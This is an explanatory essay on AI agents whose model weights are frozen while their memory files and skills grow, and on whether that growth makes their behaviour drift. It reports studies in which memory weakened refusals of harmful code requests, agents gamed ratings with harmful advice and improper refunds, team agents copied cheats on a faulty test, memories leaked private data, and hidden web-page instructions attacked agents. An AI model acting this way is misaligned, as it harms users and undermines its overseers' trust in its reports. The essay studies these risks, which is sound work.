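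OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps much of its external state in plain text files. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists them in its documentation for NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a container closed off from the rest of the machine:

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `SOUL.md` | The agent's persona, tone and style |
| `USER.md` | Information about the person it assists |
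| `IDENTITY.md` | Its name, language and emoji |
| `AGENTS.md` | Rules of behaviour, safety guidelines and how to run a session |
| `MEMORY.md` | Long-term memory, condensed from daily notes |
| `memory/` | The daily notes, one file per date |

The agent reads these files at the start of every session. Its owner can edit them directly or ask the agent to do it. If the owner asks for shorter replies on Tuesday and the agent records this in `SOUL.md`, Wednesday's replies will probably be shorter, even though the model hasn't changed.

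The files are on a persistent volume, outside the container image. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* called it a Persistent Volume Claim, which Kubernetes uses to keep a database's disk after its pod is gone. The files survive restarts and upgrades. During an upgrade, NemoClaw copies the files, replaces the container and restores them. If it can't make a complete copy, it stops before replacing anything. Only destroying the sandbox deletes the files. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on months of accumulated notes, even when its container is new and its model's weights are fixed.

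The safety guidelines and the agent's emoji are stored in the same editable folder. If one sandbox hosts several agents, each has its own copy of `AGENTS.md`, and NVIDIA warns that changes to one copy don't reach the others.

### The read, act, write loop

OpenClaw's files change when someone or something decides to edit them. *Memento-Skills* (2026) makes the editing systematic. Its unit of memory is a skill, a folder containing a written description of what to do along with helper scripts and prompts. For each task, the system goes through a loop:

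1. **Read.** A program called a router picks the skill most likely to work. If none fits, the system can write a new one.
2. **Act.** The frozen model follows the skill's steps and produces an answer.
3. **Get feedback.** A judge compares the answer with the correct one.
4. **Write.** The system updates the skill's success rate. After a wrong answer, a language model reads the record of the attempt, picks the skill most responsible and rewrites its files.

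If a skill's success rate is still below a threshold after enough attempts, the system restructures the skill or writes a replacement. It can test the new version on a made-up task and restore the old one if the test fails. Then it retries the original task. *Memento-Skills* includes a comic dialogue in which a student calls this process "a for-loop with a vector store" and the professor happily agrees. A vector store is a database that searches by similarity of meaning.

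The paper leaves the weights alone on the grounds that updating them continually costs too much and is too complicated, so most agents run on frozen models anyway. Its phrase "zero retraining cost" applies only to the large language model. The router did need training, and every rewrite and retry takes further model calls.

The developers tested the system on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Its accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher on GAIA and 20.8 points higher on the exam than that of a version that didn't improve its skills. These are relative gains of 26.2% and 116.2%, which imply accuracy of about 66% versus 52% on GAIA and 39% versus 18% on the exam. Skills carried over to new questions best when the library covered the same subjects as the benchmark. The loop also depends on a judge that has the correct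 answer, and a company answering real customers often won't have that answer at the time.

### Learning from corrections at a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested feedback closer to what a company gets. It also mentions two drawbacks of updating weights that *Memento-Skills* doesn't stress: new training can make a model lose old abilities, and each update needs new evaluation and safety checks.

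Tablan and colleagues tested an agent on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Another language model played the customer, and the agent had to find the rules by searching about 700 policy documents. A task succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent went through the full set of tasks four times, for a total of 388 conversations. The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent could search the documents but kept nothing between conversations. In the second, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and could write a lesson to a memory that started empty. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

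| Model and feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, told whether it succeeded | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as with document search alone. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. A few of those may have been luck, since a second run without memory would probably also have solved some tasks the first run missed. But successes with corrections went from 9 in the first round to 18, 16 and then 23, while the agent without memory stayed roughly level, which suggests that the memory caused the improvement.

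Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than repeat an answer it had been given to the same question, because it stored general rules of the form "when this happens, do that" and the simulated customer behaved differently each time. They also found that each model improved when it read the other's memory. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes, at 28.9%, than with its own.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because both models worked on the same 97 tasks. The borrowed notes show that one model can use rules written by another, but not that the rules help with a new kind of problem. The first round gives some evidence that they don't, because the agent did about as well on the last tasks as an agent with no memory, even though its memory already held lessons from most of the others. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule.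 Their results are still useful to a bank whose customers keep having the same problems. However, the feedback was always correct, they ran each arrangement only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

### What MemCryst gained

Xu and Wang scored MemCryst on each task before it could learn from that task, so early mistakes counted against it. Running on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, it beat all five comparison systems on seven of ten sets of tasks. The largest gains were on questions about earlier conversations. On one such test, it scored 74.2%, against 7.5% for an agent without memory. This gap is unsurprising because the agent without memory could no longer see the conversations that contained the answers. Gains in mathematics and programming were small, and on one programming test MemCryst did slightly worse than the agent without memory.

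In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent follows text instructions such as cleaning an object and putting it away, MemCryst raised the success rate from 51.5% to 63.2%. But when Xu and Wang gave the agent without memory the same navigation aids as MemCryst, it reached 56.2%, so about 7 of the 11.7 points came from the external state. With only facts in memory, the agent reached 59.8%. With only skills, it reached 50.5%, lower than with no memory, perhaps because a procedure for cleaning a cup doesn't help much when the agent doesn't know where the cup is.

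The agent continued to revise its skills after it stopped adding new ones. Over 600 household tasks, it kept five skills and revised them 154 times. An early skill for examining an object under a lamp applied if the agent could see a lamp or was holding the object, and a later version required both.

Xu and Wang also tested whether the agent benefited from the content of its memory or only from having extra text in its context. They stopped all updates and gave the agent 100 new household tasks. It succeeded on 75% with relevant records in its context and on 58% with randomly chosen records of about the same length.

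Memory doesn't always help. In the same comparison, another memory system, LightMem, lowered the score on a long-document test from 41.3% to 12.2%. Jiang and colleagues found that reported gains vary across benchmarks and depend heavily on the underlying model.

### Any computation, given enough memory

Several mathematical results address what a fixed model could do in principle. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that one existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, can carry out any computation if it has an external memory.

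The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Schuurmans chose one with 15 internal states and 2 symbols that is universal, meaning it can run any program put on its tape. The memory stores the tape, the current position and the next prompt. In each cycle, a simple program fetches the prompt, fills in the symbol at the current position and sends the completed prompt to the model. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next prompt, and the program stores all three. For example, when the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the model must reply with instructions to write a 0, move right and go to state B.

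The 15 states and 2 symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model answered every one correctly. No other prompt can come up, so the model can keep going indefinitely without a mistake.

The proof assumes that the memory has no size limit and that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Without the memory, a model that reads a limited amount of text has a limited number of possible states, so it can't perform some computations. The behaviour was also brittle, as some other models failed and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if X, do Y, otherwise do Z". Most importantly, a person wrote the program. The proof shows that suitable text exists for any computation, but not that an agent would learn it from experience.

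In this set-up, the small program that read the replies also did part of the work. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed both that program and the separate memory. They wrote one system prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine. The model adds each reply to the end of a long string of text, which serves as its memory, and reads the string from the front, a little at a time. Chatbots don't normally generate text this way, and something still has to store the string, which has no length limit.

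*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proved that there is a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The researchers constructed this transformer for the proof, so the result doesn't show what a prompt can do with an already trained model.

### What a prompt cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a limit that comes from attention, the step in which a transformer decides how much each piece of text should draw on every other piece. The pieces are called tokens, and are words or parts of words. For each token, the attention weights add up to 1. A prompt placed in front of the text takes some share $\alpha$ of the attention, and the weight of every other token shrinks by the same factor:

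$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Suppose a model processing one word assigns attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens in a customer's question. If a prompt is added and takes half of the attention, those weights fall to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still gets twice the weight of the second. No prompt can reverse their order, but further training can, because it changes the numbers the model uses to calculate these weights.

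Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts can bring out skills a model learned in training, and can combine them for some similar new tasks, but can't teach a task that needs new patterns of attention. They proved this for prefix-tuning, which puts trained numbers in front of the text at every layer of the network. Prefix-tuning is more powerful than an ordinary text prompt, so the limit applies to prompts too. This result is exact for a single layer whose other inputs stay the same. In a network with many layers, a prompt changes what the first layer passes on, so attention in later layers can change in less restricted ways.

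Later work has narrowed the conclusion. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes changed attention patterns substantially, with longer prefixes changing them more, and argues that the poor results of prefix-tuning must have another cause. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that a transformer with fixed weights and a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function between sequences. Such proofs usually rely on particular weights that training may never produce. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) avoids this by using random weights, but its prompts, like the prefixes, are made of freely chosen numbers that nobody can write in a memory file.

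Text is more limited because the number of prompts of a given length is finite. If the vocabulary has 10 tokens and the prompt, question and answer are each one token long, there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign an answer to each of the 10 questions. But there are only 10 possible prompts, so a fixed model can produce at most 10 of those assignments.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a general limit on prompting. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers accurately. This holds for text prompts whose length grows at most polynomially with the size of the task, which excludes extremely long ones. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A prompt much shorter than the task usually makes little difference, and one much longer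 can lead the model to give the same answer to different questions.

This doesn't contradict the proofs of universality, because Yu and colleagues require one prompt of limited length to serve for every question, whereas Schuurmans's system gets a new prompt at each step and can use as many steps and as much memory as it needs. Agents are somewhere in between, since they fetch different text for each task, as the $q$ in $I(q;\Xi_t)$ indicates, but have limited time and a limited context. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by treating a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks a model is facing. For some new tasks, no prompt provides enough evidence, and the weights have to be changed.

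### A memo or a memory?

An agent may learn less from keeping notes on an experience than it would from being trained on it. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Binyan Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares an agent's memory to a diary. Someone who has written a lesson in a diary has to look it up to use it, unlike someone who has absorbed it. If the agent doesn't retrieve its notes, it is only as capable as it was when it was released.

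They also derive a cost in examples. Suppose the shop has 100 promotions, and a house rule determines the discount when a customer combines two of them. There are $N = 4{,}950$ pairs. The agent stores $n$ worked examples and answers those pairs correctly. For any other pair, it looks at similar examples and gets the answer right with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

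$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha.$$

If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.6 and the shop wants 90% accuracy, it needs at least three-quarters of all the pairs, or 3,713 examples. The requirement grows with the square of the number of promotions. For a model that updates its weights with a training method suited to the rule, the number of examples depends on how complicated the rule is, so a simple rule may need far fewer.

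The argument depends on $\bar\alpha$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if the model can work out the rule from a few examples and reach 90% on new pairs, the argument no longer gives notes any disadvantage. A manager could also write down the rule itself in one line, such as "apply the larger discount first", and a capable model would then get nearly every pair right. The argument is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words and that the model didn't learn in training. Xu and colleagues haven't tested it on a leading model, and they report that existing comparisons of notes with training favour different methods on different tasks. They would keep notes, which are easy to inspect and delete, and add a carefully controlled way for selected experience to change the weights.

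Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, tried such a route. Han's system, EVAF, picks out events that are surprising and relevant to a user's goals, and trains a small adapter on them, which is a set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Han tested it on made-up histories of 200 events per user, full of distractions and requests that conflicted with the user's lasting goals. The comparison was with a system that stored every event and retrieved the three most similar. These are the results for two small models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama:

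| Test | Retrieval | EVAF |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling recent facts | 96–97% | 46–48% |
| Keeping to the user's goals | 40% | 83–90% |
| Keeping to them after the context is cleared | 39% | 81–90% |

EVAF updated the adapter only two or three times per user. It was useless for facts, where guessing would score about 50%, but much better at keeping to a goal when the relevant text wasn't in the context. A simpler way to keep an agent to its goal is a file like `SOUL.md`, which the agent rereads at every session. Such a file would help GPT-2 less, because that 2019 model is poor at following written instructions, so EVAF's advantage on goals may be smaller with current models.

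Writing to weights was also hard to control. With its original settings, EVAF scored only about 35% for keeping to goals on a larger model, Mistral-7B. Reducing training steps per update from five to two raised the score to 80%. With one step it reached 92%, but the measure of leakage from a similar user's goals also reached its maximum. On a public test of whether a system stops using outdated information, EVAF showed no statistically significant improvement over the unmodified model.

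An agent that trains an adapter no longer has a fully frozen model, even though the original weights don't change. What it has learned also becomes harder to undo. If a shop starts accepting returns of opened headphones, somebody can take a few seconds to delete a note containing the old rule. But when that rule has been trained into an adapter along with hundreds of others, the shop has to either retrain the adapter or restore a copy from before it learned the rule, which loses whatever it has learned since.

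## Does a frozen model's behaviour drift as its external state grows?

In laboratory experiments, a frozen model's behaviour often drifts as its external state grows, sometimes for the worse. Some change is intended, since people give an agent memory so that it will act differently. But it may also change in ways nobody asked for, such as obeying harmful requests it used to refuse. Researchers can test for this by making the same requests before and after the agent's memory fills up. Because the weights stay fixed, any consistent difference must come from the context.

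### Coding notes that weakened refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds of software repair tasks, the agent summarised its attempts and distilled them into general strategies. It then took RedCode-Gen, a test that asks for harmful code, with these strategies in its context. Its refusal rate was 54.4%, down from 99.4% without the strategies, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests made with the strategies in context, it presumably tried to help but wrote nothing that counted as harmful.

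Shao and colleagues call this a 45% reduction in refusals. That is right in percentage points, and nearly the same in relative terms because the starting rate was so close to 100%:

$$99.4 - 54.4 = 45.0 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{45.0}{99.4} \approx 45.3\%.$$

Safety also declined in separate experiments that retrained other models on data those models had generated. Those experiments changed the weights, so they provide no evidence about frozen models.

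The coding experiment compared an agent that had strategies in its context with one that had none, so the longer context might have caused the change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked for this. Their agents built up memories from harmless web and household tasks, and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. These are the shares of harmful web requests that succeeded:

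| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length made little difference, so the content of the memories must explain most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to get a task done, and none described when to stop, because the agents had only done harmless tasks. In some cases, the memory supplied the correct output format, which let the agent complete a task it would previously have got wrong. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household test, so part of the measured loss of safety came from the agent becoming more competent.

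### Learning to please the customer

Shao and colleagues also found what they call deployment-time reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. An agent whose memory shows that an action earned high ratings repeats that action in situations where it does harm. In one case, a medical agent whose soothing replies had been well received advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

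The researchers wrote 40 cases covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company.

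They also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 rounds and tested it with ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before that, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Its memory of these events was accurate. As with the configuration changes that caused outages at Google and Cloudflare, the cause was in the log but nobody had foreseen the effect. However, this was one agent in one scenario, and ten questions give only a rough measurement.

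An overlapping team repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, give the share of unsafe answers without and with the histories. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each model:

| Domain | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40% → 100% | 50% → 90% | 40% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 48% → 81% |
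| Service | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 89% |
| Medicine | 0% → 50% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 64% |
| Finance | 0% → 0% | 0% → 20% | 10% → 60% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 32% |

Behaviour changed most in customer service and least in finance. In sales, nearly half of the answers were unsafe before the models had any history, so memory explains only part of the final figure. GPT-5.2 didn't change in finance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't change in any domain. Each domain seems to have had only ten cases, so a single answer changes the result by ten percentage points.

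Claude's result doesn't mean its behaviour is stable in general. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used a different memory system, the same model carried out more harmful requests after gaining experience, in both the web and household settings.

Both teams tried to fix the problem by adding instructions to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat memories as reference material, not rules. In their coding test, this cut harmful output from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Liu and colleagues added safety instructions and reminders, which eliminated all of GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but none of those in customer service. Two other models became slightly less safe in sales.

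### Does more memory mean more drift?

A before-and-after test can't tell us whether behaviour keeps changing as the memory grows. Watching an agent over time can also mislead. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated as the company approached collapse, but this also happened with an assistant that had no memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

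The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, or probes. They blamed memory for a violation only if the agent behaved safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had retrieved. If $n(\ell)$ is the number of such violations after $\ell$ interactions, the rate is

$$q(\ell) = \frac{n(\ell)}{40}.$$

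In simulated medical and university offices, the rate generally rose with $\ell$. It reached 30–50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed flat, often at 10–20%, for a system that kept only recent exchanges. Shuffling the interactions mostly left the upward trend in place, so the amount and content of the stored material mattered more than its order. In one violation, outside creditors asked about the state of a portfolio, and the assistant told them the number of active deals from an internal record.

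This is the most direct evidence that drift can grow with external state, but the rates would be lower in ordinary use because the researchers picked probes that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also can't register an improvement, because it ignores cases where memory prevented a violation.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenClaw, the personal agent that keeps its memory in text files, and on a related platform, SecLaw. The agent's memory already contained a note describing a workflow that would expose passwords. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, though least for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 probes) and 30% on SecLaw. The researchers suspect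 that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and made handling passwords seem routine. The first explanation would be an effect of length, which Zhao and colleagues found to be small, though in a different kind of test.

Behaviour needn't drift gradually. In Zhao and colleagues' household test, unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first, then mostly levelled off and did not fall back, although it got worse in longer runs. The customer-service agent's behaviour changed after a single refund. A team that tracks only the size of an agent's memory could easily miss the entry responsible for a change like that.

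### How "mild" turns into "very spicy"

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, name three ways in which a memory can go wrong without an attacker:

- **Semantic drift** is the distortion of facts as an agent repeatedly summarises them.
- **Procedural drift** is the reinforcement of a poor way of doing something. An agent might find a clumsy workaround for a simple task, save it and never look for a better one.
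- **Goal drift** is a gradual shift away from the agent's original instructions as biases build up in its memory.

Their example of semantic drift begins with a user who says, "I like mild spicy food." When the agent later condenses its notes, it drops the word "mild" and writes that the user likes spicy food. At the next condensation, it writes that the user loves very spicy food, and it ends up recommending wings made with extremely hot ghost peppers. If the agent has kept only its latest summary, it can't correct the second mistake, because it has no record of the word "mild" to check against.

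Lam and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the current memory $M_T$, after $T$ updates, and a true record $K$:

$$\delta = 1 - \text{sim}\big(E(M_T),\,E(K)\big).$$

Here $E$ converts text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures how closely two such lists match. The formula may understate the problem in the paper's own example. Two sentences about liking spicy food could easily have a similarity of 0.9, which gives a drift of only 0.1, even though one of them leads to a meal that is painful to eat.

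They also argue that if each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error after $T$ updates is at most $T\varepsilon$, and that regularly checking the memory against an unalterable log would keep it lower. They ran no experiments. The spicy food example is an illustration, and they list their main predictions as hypotheses for others to test.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a memory system that read two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure in neither email. In their tests, systems that often retrieved summaries tended to have more violations than those that retrieved the original text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that many agents stray from their goals under pressure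 from their context, and warns that one agent can inherit the problem from another.

Behaviour can also drift when every note is accurate. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had memories of users' traits, such as impatience or a concern about cost, on tasks to which those traits didn't apply. All eight models chose worse settings for their tools. The failure rate was 38–83%, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined their scenarios as a stress test, so these rates, too, are probably higher than in normal use.

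### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

When agents work in teams, their external state can include one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, each with its design and predictions registered in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent again for every round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete as specified. Working alone, 7% of agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated anyway, typically by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

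Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing each teammate's submission from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These two groups formed as the teams worked, so they might have differed in other ways, but later experiments with prepared files confirmed the effect. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Adding two more raised it only to 100% and 94%.

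Rejecting cheats didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the file also cheated. The file still contained code that passed the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

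Every agent used a released model whose weights stayed fixed throughout, but the models behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

### How long do the changes last?

The cheating was mostly short-lived. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem. The habit persisted while the earlier exchange was still in context, but little of it carried over through the notes. It is still unknown whether a cheat saved in long-term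 memory would have a lasting effect.

Clearing or shortening the context doesn't always restore the earlier behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far models drifted from their usual assistant persona during long programming sessions. When a conversation gets too long, the software often replaces it with a summary. Across 169 such replacements in 57 sessions, the average effect on the drift was close to zero.

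Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried undoing one part of an agent's external state. Tallam changed the agent's description of itself from careful to decisive, and let it collect memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Another model scored how strongly its answers showed the new style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. With the original description restored but the memories kept, it fell only to 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

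$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

The online shop had a similar problem when it restored an old image but kept the new database. However, Tallam used only five tasks and one family of models, and did not test an agent that kept the original description while dealing with the same impatient users. Such an agent might have become just as decisive because its users wanted it to.

### When memory did no harm

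Memory can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own `SOUL.md` files. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one for each of the other two. Moltbook happened to be full of posts about security, which apparently influenced what the agent wrote in its file. A forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

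Zhao and colleagues got a comparable result by storing examples in which the agent had refused harmful requests. These prevented most of the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too readily.

Sometimes stored text has no effect because it never gets into the context. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether agents get better at puzzles over a long series of tasks. Every hour, the OpenClaw agent looked for memories worth copying into `MEMORY.md`, the file it reads at every session. It never copied one, because a memory first had to turn up in several different searches and none did. The agent met previously solved tasks 333 times and never retrieved its earlier answer. Keeping the memory made no measurable difference to its performance. This was partly because the researchers had left memory search unconfigured, but a shorter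 run with search configured gave much the same result. The external state of an agent like this grows while its behaviour stays stable, but its owner gets little benefit from the memory.

### From short tests to long use

These experiments are much better evidence that drift can happen than of how often it does. Shao and colleagues wrote most of their histories so that the highest-rated action would be the wrong one, whereas a real shop might reward bad refunds often or never. The researchers also chose the memory systems, which can greatly affect drift. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments, a system that kept only recent exchanges hardly drifted. Many of the safety scores came from AI judges. Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared theirs with human ratings and found about 91% agreement, which is good but leaves room for error when the differences are small.

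The tests were also short compared with the months or years people may keep an agent. The coding agent had three rounds of experience, the customer-service agent had 100 rounds, and Zhao and colleagues stopped at about 800 steps. Problems might build up over a longer period, but owners might also notice bad notes and delete them, which none of these experiments allowed.

Long records of agents in real use are scarce. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a 23-day deployment of one agent, which operated on 19 of those days and kept logs detailed enough to reconstruct its decisions. Its developers call their evidence limited, and they have not yet compared several copies of the agent or tested the effect of each component. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little research on whether a problem stays fixed once an agent starts learning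 again. Google has published a table of outage triggers based on thousands of incident reports over seven years, but nobody has yet published an equivalent for agents.

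## Where does the comparison between servers and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

With so few long records of agents at work, the history of servers is useful evidence about frozen models, provided the two are alike in the ways that matter. The broad outline is the same, since in both cases many identical copies of a fixed part read changeable information from outside. The individual parts match less well:

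| On a server | In an AI system | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Weights | Good, in that every copy is identical. But weights mix skills with facts, and nobody can list what is in them |
| Configuration service | System prompt | Fair. Both change behaviour without a rebuild, but a program applies a setting exactly, while a model may misread a prompt or not follow it |
| Database | Retrieval store and agent memory | Fair. Both outlast a session, but a stored sentence can also act as an instruction |
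| Feature flag | Enabled tools and skills | Good for tools, which somebody switches on or off. Weak for skills, because a flag selects code already in the image, while a skill brings in new instructions |
| Replacing a server | Releasing a new model | Weak. A new image can change one library and leave the rest alone, while a new model changes many behaviours at once |
| Secrets store | No close match | A model needs no password to produce text |

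Engineers deliberately kept data such as prices out of the shop's image, but the same weights that let a model write English also hold whatever it learned about typical return policies. Freezing the weights therefore freezes some information that a server team would have kept in a database. As that information goes out of date, people have an extra reason to supply newer facts through the context.

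In some ways, replacing a server is more like starting a new session than like releasing a new model. A new session clears the conversation, much as a new server starts with a clean disk, and then the agent reads its memory files again.

An agent's tools may need secrets, such as a password to reach the shop's database. Ordinary software can handle the password without showing it to the model. If the password got into the context, the model could repeat it to a customer.

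### Why change went into settings

Similar parts don't guarantee similar histories. The precedent applies to AI only if the causes that moved change out of server images also affect models. For servers, the argument has three premises:

1. People still needed to change what the system did.
2. They had somewhere outside the image to make the change.
3. Changing things there was faster than building a new image.

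The need for change is just as strong with AI as with servers. A shop's return policy will change regardless of whether an employee or an AI agent answers customers. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied the edit histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub. Consecutive edits were less than a week apart in 83.1% of cases and more than a month apart in only 6.0%. These figures overstate how often a typical skill changes, because the researchers left out skills with three or fewer recorded changes. Even in their sample, 58.5% of skills had fewer than five edits after the first version.

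The outside channel is harder to avoid for a model than for a server. A server can run without a configuration service, but a model does nothing useful until it gets some text. People can choose whether to store that text for next time, and many do. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3.8 million skill files in public GitHub repositories nine months after the AI company Anthropic introduced the format.

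Speed is where the two cases differ most. After a ten-minute trial, Facebook's settings reached its servers in about 15 seconds, and an image takes minutes to build. *Immutable Server* notes that being able to start new servers quickly was a key reason Netflix used the pattern. Replacement was already fast, then, and engineers still put frequent changes into settings. A new model can take months to train and test. Suppose an image takes 20 minutes, a model takes 90 days, and a setting or a note takes 15 seconds:

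$$\frac{20 \text{ minutes}}{15 \text{ seconds}} = 80, \qquad \frac{90 \text{ days}}{15 \text{ seconds}} \approx 518{,}000.$$

If settings were attractive when they were 80 times faster, notes should be far more so.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because teaching a model one rule doesn't require a new model. A small adapter like Han's may be enough, though it still needs testing and is harder to undo than a note.

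Many companies don't have this choice, because they rent a model over the internet and can change its weights only if the provider offers a way to do so. Server teams had two ways to make a change and preferred the faster one for small changes, but these companies may have only one.

### What a note can do that a setting can't

The causal argument explains why people would use external state, but an agent's notes differ from a server's settings in ways that make the results harder to predict.

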